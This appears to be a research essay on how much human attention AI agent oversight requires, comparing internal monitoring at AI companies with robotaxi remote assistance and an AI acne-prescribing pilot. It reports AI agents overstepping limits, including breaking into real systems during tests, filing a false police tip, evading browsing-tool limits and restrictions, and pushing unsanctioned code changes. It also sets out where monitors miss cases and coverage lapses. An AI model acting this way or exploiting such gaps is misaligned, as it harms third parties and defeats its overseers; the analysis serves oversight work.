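Developers' own reports fit both readings. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, 52.3% check the result afterward, and 50.5% set limits in advance. Interruption and approval rates don't capture the last two, which favors the reading that developers oversee agents differently rather than less. But 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring, and 31.8% pay less attention once it has proved reliable. One interviewee said that if he had three hours to deliver something, he would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

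Supervision does shrink, then, for a sizable minority. If other users are like the testers, they were catching few problems through the approvals they no longer give, so the decline may matter less than it seems. By May 2026, Anthropic was also more cautious about relying on interruptions. It wrote that this approach "too is fallible" because users have to be technical and attentive enough to notice when an agent goes off track. The company expects noticing to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands, and harder still when one person runs several agents at once.

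## Inside AI companies: who reads what the agents do

Anthropic's employees already run several agents at once. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on usage logs, calendars, surveys and interviews to study how this has changed their work. Agents first worked more hours than employees in March 2026, and by August they were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, so the ratio was doubling about every two months.

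Employees at an AI company check the work they asked agents to do because they need it to be right. Safety staff look for agents doing things nobody asked for, mostly by reading what an automated monitor flags.

### How the agents' hours add up

As Park (2026) explains in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, the researchers counted only interactive sessions that employees started themselves. They added up the time agents spent generating text and using tools, including subagents' time (subagents are helpers that an agent launches for part of a job), and left out any wait of more than 30 minutes. They counted 40 hours a week for each employee.

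A ratio of six therefore means 240 agent hours a week per employee, or one or two agents running day and night. In the research organization, the ratio was 19, which means 760 hours a week, or four or five agents running continuously. For a company of about 3,500 people, the average of 240 hours comes to 840,000 agent hours a week. The full total is probably higher, because the count excludes agents that no employee started directly. If employees actually work 60 hours a week, the ratio drops from six to four.

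The supervision ratio would be six to one only if employees did nothing but supervise. Someone who spends a quarter of the working day supervising agents has 24 agent hours to cover for every hour of attention. Agents had also begun to require human input less often. In 2025, Anthropic reported that the number of actions Claude Code took between human inputs had risen from about ten to about 20 within six months.

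### How much of the output staff could read

The researchers estimated reading time from the text that agents produced in interactive sessions, assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. By that estimate, even non-technical employees would need about half their work week to read everything their agents write.

Hochstein's (2026) blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* shows that the departments differ enormously. The last column of the table adds the share of the output an employee would read in four hours a week.

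| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Share read in four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 33% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 15% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 9% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 0.9% |

The engineering figure is more than six million words a week, which would take 212 hours to read even at twice the assumed speed. The assumed speed of 250 words a minute is, if anything, too high, because it is a pace for reading ordinary prose, and checking is slower. The judges in Khan and colleagues' debate experiment read at most about 100 words a minute, including the time they took to decide. At their pace, the half week for non-technical staff becomes about 50 hours, and the engineering figure becomes about 1,100 hours.

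An engineer may care only about a coding agent's final change and skip the failed attempts and replaced drafts that came before it. But if the agent deleted a colleague's files while working, the evidence is in the output that the engineer skipped.

### Agents that wait, and people who manage them

In the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck for what agents produce.

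The 80% figure includes nights, so it overstates how often an agent sits idle while its user is at work. Suppose a session stays open for 24 hours and the employee works eight of them. An agent that waits 80% of the time waits 19.2 hours. If it stops when the employee leaves, 16 of those hours are the employee's time off, and the remaining 3.2 are 40% of the working day. The employee can recover only those 3.2 hours by answering faster. The agent can use the other 16 only if it continues without asking anyone, and a company that wants more output has a strong reason to let it.

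Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. For safety, some of the waiting is welcome, because an agent waiting for an answer isn't acting without one.

The requests are hard to prioritize, however. One engineer in the study compared agents to children who make as much fuss about opening a juice box as about a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this with a point automation researchers made more than 20 years ago, that a machine needs some model of what people are doing and what they know in order to work well with them. Claude's agents evidently lack a good one. An employee has to open each request to find out whether it matters, so even trivial ones take up attention.

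Employees have responded with what the study calls meta-work, or managing agents instead of doing the job itself. This includes writing instructions that Claude can reuse, planning and reviewing for other agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and documenting ways of working. An automated classifier judged 2,000 one-line summaries of employees' chats to measure it. Meta-work's share rose from 10% to 22%, and was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%.

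These are shares of chats, so they don't convert directly into hours. Not all of this work is oversight, either. Writing reusable instructions, for instance, mainly makes agents more productive. In some of the meta-work, employees delegate the reading to agents. They have set up an agent to sort other agents' requests, and they have agents review one another's output.

Meetings are also taking up more of the time that employees could spend reading. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage others spend 16% more. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the overall increase to the company's growth.

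### Whether the code got worse

If employees were letting a lot of bad work through, one might expect the code to have gotten worse. Wilmers and colleagues tested this by comparing code a person's agents wrote with code that person wrote by hand in the same month and directory. They measured how much of each people deleted within 90 days, how much they removed in bug fixes, and how often they explicitly reversed a change. They also counted signs of shortcuts, such as notes to fix something later and tests that pass only sometimes. Park reports that the rates of deletion and reversal were the same for both kinds of code.

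This is a good comparison because it controls for differences between people, months and parts of the code. It doesn't control for the choice of task, and employees may keep the hardest work for themselves. More seriously, people delete or reverse bad code only after they notice the problem. If they read less carefully, mistakes stay in place longer, and the rates can look healthy for that reason.

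At the same error rate, more code also means more bad code. Engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) per person as in December 2025. Suppose one commit in 50 needs reversing. An engineer who used to make 50 commits a month would have had about one bad commit to find, and would now have about five among 255.

The researchers also compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, and found that the adopters added far more code afterward. They acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random. Anthropic tripled in size within a year, which makes it harder to separate the effects of AI and growth. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis because the company released only aggregate figures. Anthropic also sells the product it was studying, so the findings that are awkward for it, such as how little of the output anyone can read, are probably more trustworthy.

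### The monitoring funnel

Safety staff can't read everything either, so AI companies have a monitor check every session it can reach, and people read only what it flags.

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, and one in 100,000 is bad. The monitor flags all ten bad sessions, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. At ten minutes per flag, the 1,010 flags take 168 hours to review, which is a full day's work for 21 people. Agents also run at weekends, so the company needs about 29 reviewers on five-day weeks. Each reviewer on duty reads 48 flags a day, but only 1% of flags are correct, so a reviewer finds a bad session about every other day.

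The workload depends mostly on the false-positive rate, as the table shows for the same ten bad sessions.

| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | Flags a day | Reviewers needed each day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,010 | 209 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,010 | 21 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 110 | 2.3 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 20 | 0.4 | 50% |

A company can move down the table by building a better monitor or by raising the threshold for a flag. Raising the threshold costs less but lets more bad sessions through. If a higher threshold cuts the false flags from 1,000 to 100 but makes the monitor miss half the bad sessions, the company needs about 19 fewer reviewers a day and overlooks five more bad sessions. A manager would see the saving immediately but might not learn about the five sessions for months.

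Ten minutes per flag is also optimistic about how quickly people work. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer reads 2,500 words in that time. If the agents of each Anthropic engineer or researcher work a combined 240 to 760 hours a week, the reading times in the study imply that an hour of agent work produces about 8,000 to 27,000 words. Reading a whole one-hour session would take between half an hour and an hour and three-quarters, and the company in the example would need roughly 70 to 220 reviewers a day instead of 21. With only ten minutes, reviewers have to rely on the monitor to direct them to the right passage.

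### What OpenAI discloses

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Its monitor at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and examined everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI had run the system for five months on tens of millions of trajectories (full records of an agent's work on a task). About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

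If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert for one trajectory in 30,000. The false-positive rate in the worked example would have produced 30,000 flags, 30 times as many. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts amount to about seven a day, which one person could review in a little over an hour at ten minutes each. Ten minutes may be far too little, since these alerts are serious enough to go to the company's safety oversight and security investigation teams. But even at three hours each, they would take 3,000 hours over the five months, or the work of about four people.

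The number of reviewers may therefore depend more on how quickly OpenAI wants cases reviewed. The company says it sends more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes at least 4.2 full-time employees, although seven alerts a day would leave them idle most of the time. Putting someone on call would be cheaper but slower. In 30 minutes, an agent that takes 100 actions an hour can take another 50 before the case reaches a person. OpenAI checks actions after the agent has taken them, and hopes a faster monitor could eventually check them first.

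A low alert count can mean that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses a lot. OpenAI's evidence for the first explanation is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, plus others they hadn't. This test is useful, but employees report only what they notice, and the reading times at Anthropic suggest that they notice a small part of what agents do. The monitor also doesn't cover all traffic. Even if the uncovered share is only 0.1%, it would include about 30,000 trajectories on the same assumption, mostly from custom or local setups.

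### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the company's safeguards into asynchronous monitoring, in which software checks what agents have already done, and interventions that block an action. The blocking measures include sandboxes, classifiers and reviews of proposed code changes. The company makes separate arguments about reversible harm, which a late reviewer can still help to undo, and irreversible harm.

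A search Anthropic ran in the summer of 2026 gives actual numbers for a funnel. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected to the internet.

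The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts with the help of an AI agent and found three of the cases. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, staff found transcripts of runs with internet access that the first search had not included. These contained the fourth case, which dated from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases again, but no others as severe. At ten minutes per transcript, people would need 1.5 million hours, or about 770 person-years, to read all 9.2 million, and almost 12 person-years to read even the first 141,000.

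So the second stage of this funnel used more AI where the worked example uses human reviewers. That allowed Anthropic to tolerate a flag rate 19 times as high as the example's. It also means that the reassuring finding of no further serious cases rests mainly on Claude's judgment of other Claude models. The search did find the four known cases again, which is decent evidence that it worked, but four cases are a small test.

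The August report disclosed other gaps in coverage. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month period in which Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were not running on exchanges with contractors, which left about 400,000 exchanges a day unscreened. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists another section of the August report about agents that ran unmonitored and without restrictions with access to sensitive resources.

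Gaps like these are easy to miss because they shorten the review queue. Reviewers fall behind and complain when a monitor flags too much, but not when it isn't running on part of the traffic.

### What outside reviewers could check

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they use and monitor AI internally. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made one that was hard to shut down, but it expected this to change considerably within months.

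The companies could redact information about themselves, or leave the project without anyone announcing it. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. So the public mostly learns only what the companies are willing to release about their internal monitoring.

In a separate review in March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed and suspected there was more. METR also said its confidence rested partly on the model's having been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

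A few weeks without a known incident are good evidence against a disaster that everyone would notice at once, but weaker evidence against incidents that are harder to detect. The January break-in took about seven months to find, and the record looked clean until then.

METR returned to the subject in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought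 the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That last point deserves some weight because Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let it through without redactions. But the review was light, and the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

Better information may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers regularly publish measurements of how well they oversee their agents, and includes a first set from Anthropic. The company also plans to bring in outside evaluators with the same kind of access as its internal risk teams. The most useful figures for comparing companies would be the share of sessions a monitor covers, the number of flags, the hours people spend on those flags, and the time from an action to its discovery.

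### A false police tip and a blocked code change

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, Fortune reported in October. The tip ended up as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists using sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action. In the others, Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal impact. That seems fair for a tip that went to spam, although a police department might have lost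 days if it had acted on it.

Delay does the most harm when a behavior repeats. Suppose one session in a million goes wrong in a particular way, and the company runs a million sessions a day, as in the worked example. If staff learn about the first case within 30 minutes, they can probably fix the cause before the second, but if they take two months, about 60 cases will have occurred.

The other incident happened in July at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and, as is usual in such tests, switched off the safeguards that block hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the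 exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Among other unsanctioned actions, it tried to change a software project's code, but a human maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, stopped it.

Finding a bad run would have taken little reading. Nine of the 43 runs were bad, so a person who read five at random would have had a 71% chance of finding at least one. But reading transcripts afterward would not have protected the people the model had already affected. The maintainer's check helped because it came before the change took effect.

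It also cost the institute and Anthropic nothing. Maintainers read proposed changes as part of their normal work, so their time doesn't appear in any AI developer's oversight budget. A developer that relies on maintainers is using labor it doesn't pay for or control. If agents send maintainers many more changes, each one is likely to get less attention.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the summer's security incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' tendency toward motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests, and in October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Without internet access, an agent can't submit a false tip to a police website, whether or not anyone reads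 the transcript.

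## Robotaxis and automated prescriptions: one person for many machines

Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, has about 70 people on duty to help some 3,000 driverless cars. In Utah, an AI system has been prescribing acne treatments since October 2026, and after the first 500 patients a physician checks only a sample of its decisions.

### What a remote assistant does

Waymo's remote assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. When a car meets something ambiguous, its software sends a request to an available assistant trained for that kind of request. Sometimes the assistant only has to check whether the cabin is clean or empty, and sometimes they have to suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software can reject their advice. The assistant then returns to a pool and waits for a request from any other car.

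In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that a truck should be safe even if nobody responds, because it can pull off the freeway by itself. Waymo wrote that its cars wait an average of "a matter of seconds" for an answer from remote staff, and usually resolve the question before the answer arrives. Tesla gives its staff more control. As a last resort, they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, which takes one person's full attention.

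### 43 cars per person

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The fleet drove over four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars per assistant.

But some of those cars are parked or charging. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles an hour, driving four million miles a week takes 267,000 hours, so about 1,600 cars are moving at an average moment, or 23 per assistant. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, the work of 294 full-time employees. That is 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride, including the time assistants spend waiting for requests.

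Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, was more open about how often its cars needed help. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes the company's 2023 figures of one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and over 98% of sessions answered within three seconds. Gizmodo reported its chief executive's comment that cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Together, these figures imply that an assistant was busy between 30% of the time (15 cars at 2%) and 80% (20 cars at 4%). Cruise grounded its driverless fleet that autumn after a collision that injured a pedestrian.

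A commentary on Human Progress cites Waymo's ratio as proof that its cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. This is right if measured by driving time. If each assistant helps one car at a time and 23 cars are moving for each assistant, cars can be getting help at most 4.4% of the time. But Cruise's 2% to 4% is also below that limit, so Waymo's higher ratio doesn't show that its cars need less help than Cruise's did.

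*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, which is the figure that would settle the question. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially but treats the number as a trade secret. The staffing figures are also becoming outdated. Waymo served six US cities in February, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that it served 15 by August, with its cars still encountering situations they aren't programmed to handle.

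The ratio also counts only remote assistants, whom Waymo's letter calls a relatively small part of the staff behind the fleet. The letter also lists mechanics, electricians, security staff and the professional drivers who test its technology. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviews a depot worker about what passengers leave on the back seat. The crews who fetch stranded cars and the managers who handle incidents are part of oversight, though cleaning is not, because remote advice can't move a stranded car. Engineers also affect what remote assistants have to handle. At Motional, another of the seven companies, unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, after engineers improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles.

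### The night the requests came together

On December 20, 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo had at first withheld the number of stalled cars as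 a trade secret.

Suppose a blackout makes 400 cars ask for help at the same moment, all 70 assistants are free, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The last car waits three minutes for its answer, and by then the first cars may have reached another dark traffic light and asked again. On a normal day, 70 people are enough because few cars need help at once, but in a blackout, cars throughout the area need it at the same time.

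Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was adjusting them to its current scale. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and can mark a blacked-out area so that cars there request confirmation less often. This saves staff time but means the cars will act with less human confirmation. The change is probably reasonable, since the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

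The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that at least three stopped cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. An article from Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a remote assistant might have to free one car before another could move. That is difficult if the system treats every car's request separately.

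Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are. If they have too much to do, it can bring in more staff, shift requests to another center or take robotaxis out of service. The last option cuts the fleet to what the staff can handle, but Zoox has to act before a queue forms.

Fast answers can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car was able to reject the advice but followed it.

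### Acne prescriptions in Utah

*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes a one-year pilot in which an AI platform from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of physician review. The platform doesn't decide when a physician reviews its work. The last row of the table assumes, for illustration, 400 new patients a week and a weekly sample of 20.

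| Patients | What the physician does | Reviews per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out | 1 |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterward | 1 |
| 501 onward | Reviews a weekly sample afterward | 0.05 |

At an assumed three minutes per review, reviewing the first 500 patients takes a physician 25 hours, and later reviews take one hour a week. By the 10,000th patient, the physician would have reviewed about 975 decisions, or roughly one in ten. Although each of the first 500 patients gets a review, after the 100th the physician can correct a bad prescription but can no longer stop it from going out.

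If the physician finds no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate is probably below 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without an error, the limit is 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every error. Ruling out much rarer failures takes far more cases.

A weekly sample of 20 reveals much less. Even if the sample contains no errors, that week's error rate could be as high as 14%. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, about four of the week's 400 patients get the wrong treatment. The sample has only an 18% chance of including any of them, and finding the first would take five or six weeks on average. A year of such samples adds up to 1,040 reviews. If none of them finds an error, that is enough to rule out an error rate above 0.3%, but only if the system stays the same all year. If a software update makes it worse in the spring, the clean reviews from the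 winter are no longer evidence about the current version.

Utah had already tried a different schedule with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician had to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers would then randomly sample about 10%. With a percentage, the number of reviews grows with the service, so the share of patients covered doesn't shrink as it would with a fixed weekly sample.

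Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). If the other 1% were all errors, a physician checking 250 renewals would have an 8% chance of seeing none. The next 10,000 renewals would contain about 100 errors, and a 10% sample would include about ten of them. The real number of errors may be lower, since physicians also disagree with one another.

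Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board wrote a letter strongly recommending suspension of the Doctronic pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the state's reply a day later, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Utah still approved the Nolla pilot that autumn.

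Nolla has its own reasons to check more than a small sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to avoid liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs.

Staff find different problems by reviewing random samples than by answering requests for help. A car sends a request when its confidence is low, so staff can influence difficult cases as they happen but may never see a confident mistake. A physician who reviews randomly chosen prescriptions will sometimes find a confident mistake, but only after the patient has the prescription. A company could use both methods, and a small random sample would add little staff time.

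### When a high ratio works

One person can cover many machines if each machine can stop safely, detects when it needs help, sends requests that people can resolve in seconds, and makes errors that people notice quickly. On an ordinary day, robotaxis nearly meet all four conditions. A remote assistant can often judge a situation from the car's cameras, and a bad route usually becomes obvious within moments. The acne system can also stop easily by not prescribing, in which case the patient can see a doctor. Its errors take longer to notice, but restricting it to topical treatments limits the harm.

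The blackout adds a fifth condition, which is that the machines don't all need help at once.

A software agent on a long task can usually stop safely by pausing before its next command, whereas a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance. But stopping halfway through some software tasks, such as moving a company's live database, can be worse than finishing or never starting.

Agents are less reliable at recognizing when they need help. As the Claude Code cases showed, an agent that mistakenly treats an action as authorized doesn't pause for approval.

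Keeping questions short is probably the hardest condition to meet. A remote assistant needs to know little about what the car did an hour ago, while someone approving a code change after three hours of agent work may need to know what the agent tried and why. Under the old robotics rule for how many machines one person can run, one person can cover 43 agents with 30-second questions only if each agent works alone for about 21 minutes between questions. If each question takes ten minutes to understand, that time rises to more than seven hours. A company can shorten the questions by showing people only the next command, but the testers who answered prompts like that in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous ones.

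A failed test shows up within minutes, but a security flaw can stay hidden for months. Anthropic took about seven months to find a break-in by one of its models. Having one person oversee many machines is therefore easier to defend when a program can test the work than when faults appear only in use.

Agents may also need help at the same time, because many of them run on the same model and depend on the same outside services. If one of those services fails, thousands of agents could send requests within minutes, as the cars did in San Francisco. For most of them, waiting would only delay their work. But if a company lets its agents go ahead whenever nobody answers in time, it loses the human check when the most agents are requesting it.

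## How the human hours grow with task length and capability

Waymo can plan its staffing around a ratio of cars to people because a taxi ride next year will be about as long as one today. Companies, however, give AI agents longer tasks every few months, and newer agents fail less often on work of a given difficulty. Both changes affect how many human hours oversight needs, but the effect depends on the oversight scheme.

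### Four ways the cost can grow

Training a learned Blocker takes human time only once, such as the four hours people spent watching for the Pong Blocker. If a Blocker generalizes to new situations, the human hours it needs don't depend on how long the agents run. A reward model is similar, except that developers need fresh labels whenever training has changed the system too much for the old ones to fit.

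If debate's assumptions hold, it takes a fixed amount of human time per task, because each debate ends in one human judgment whether the disputed work took an hour or a year.

Permission prompts take a fixed amount of human time per action. If an agent took ten times as many actions, a developer's 13 minutes of answering prompts would become more than two hours. Monitor alerts and robotaxis' requests for help also grow with activity, but from a much lower base, because only a small share of events reaches a person.

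Checking a nearly safe system takes more human time the safer it is, because people must review more cases to find each failure. The careful Pong agent, for example, rarely tried the forbidden move. The same problem arises when people review random cases to show that failures are rare.

| Pattern | Schemes | If tasks get ten times longer | If failures get ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid once | Learned blocker, reward model | No change, if it generalizes | A blocker takes about ten times as long to train |
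| Fixed per task | Debate | No change, if its assumptions hold | No change |
| Proportional to actions | Permission prompts, monitor alerts, robotaxi requests | Ten times the hours | Little change |
| Rising as failures get rarer | Random checks of a nearly safe system | Same number of reviews, but each may take longer | Ten times the hours |

Companies can swap one pattern of growth in human hours for another. Claude Code's auto mode replaced most permission prompts with a classifier, which Anthropic builds and maintains for all its users. But someone must then show that the classifier rarely approves a disastrous action, and that takes more reviews as such errors become rarer.

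### The rule of three

Suppose each case fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n cases in a row contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. If a reviewer checks n cases and finds nothing wrong, any failure rate that would make such a clean run very unlikely can be ruled out. Statisticians usually set "very unlikely" at 5%, which gives 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

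The last step gives the rule of three because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

Showing that failures occur less than once in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 reviews that find no failures. At a minute each, those reviews take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's work. Showing that failures occur less than once in a million cases takes 50,000 hours. If the reviewer finds one failure, the once-in-100,000 claim requires about 474,000 reviews instead of 300,000.

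All this assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. If the reviewer notices only 13.6% of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the same proof takes about 2.2 million reviews, or nearly 37,000 hours. As with the prescription reviews in Utah, a clean record applies only to the version reviewed, so a developer would have to repeat the reviews for each new model or argue that it is at least as safe as the old one.

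Sampling where failures are more likely can reduce the work. Suppose the 1% of cases a monitor rates riskiest contain 90% of the failures. An overall failure rate of one in 100,000 then means about nine failures per 10,000 risky cases. About 3,300 reviews of risky cases that find no failures are enough to rule out a rate that high, and they take 56 hours instead of 5,000.

This calculation depends on the 90% figure being right. If the risky cases contain only 10% of the failures, the same 3,300 reviews show only that the overall rate is below nine in 100,000. Checking the figure means looking for failures among the cases the monitor rates as safe, where they are rarest. A developer can plant known failures and count how many the monitor catches, but this tests the monitor only on the kinds of failure that someone has thought of.

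Xu and colleagues staged dangerous situations by starting agents next to obstacles. This approach has a similar limit, because the result can't be turned into a failure rate for ordinary use without knowing how often agents end up next to obstacles.

### How fast tasks are getting longer

METR's time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the usual measure of how long a task an AI system can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. For each AI system, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human task time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It describes how difficult a task the system can handle, and the system usually finishes several times faster than a person.

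In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It credits both figures to The Information, a news site. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold in a year.

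The growth has sped up. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days for models since 2023. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier.

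The length of the horizon is less certain than its growth. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The new set of tasks includes longer ones, but most of its human times are estimates, because few people have been paid to spend weeks on a test. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the earlier data with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 40 hours into 17 or 92.

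Equal multiples of human task time aren't always equal steps in difficulty for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the systems than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. This matters for predicting capabilities, but less for estimating review time, which depends on how much work there is to check.

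METR's tasks are also tidier than real ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the chart-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Some of the gap may come from tasks that employees describe badly or that nobody could complete, and an 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one. But a manager planning review time for ordinary work should probably start closer to the internal figures than to a work week.

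### One task, two projections

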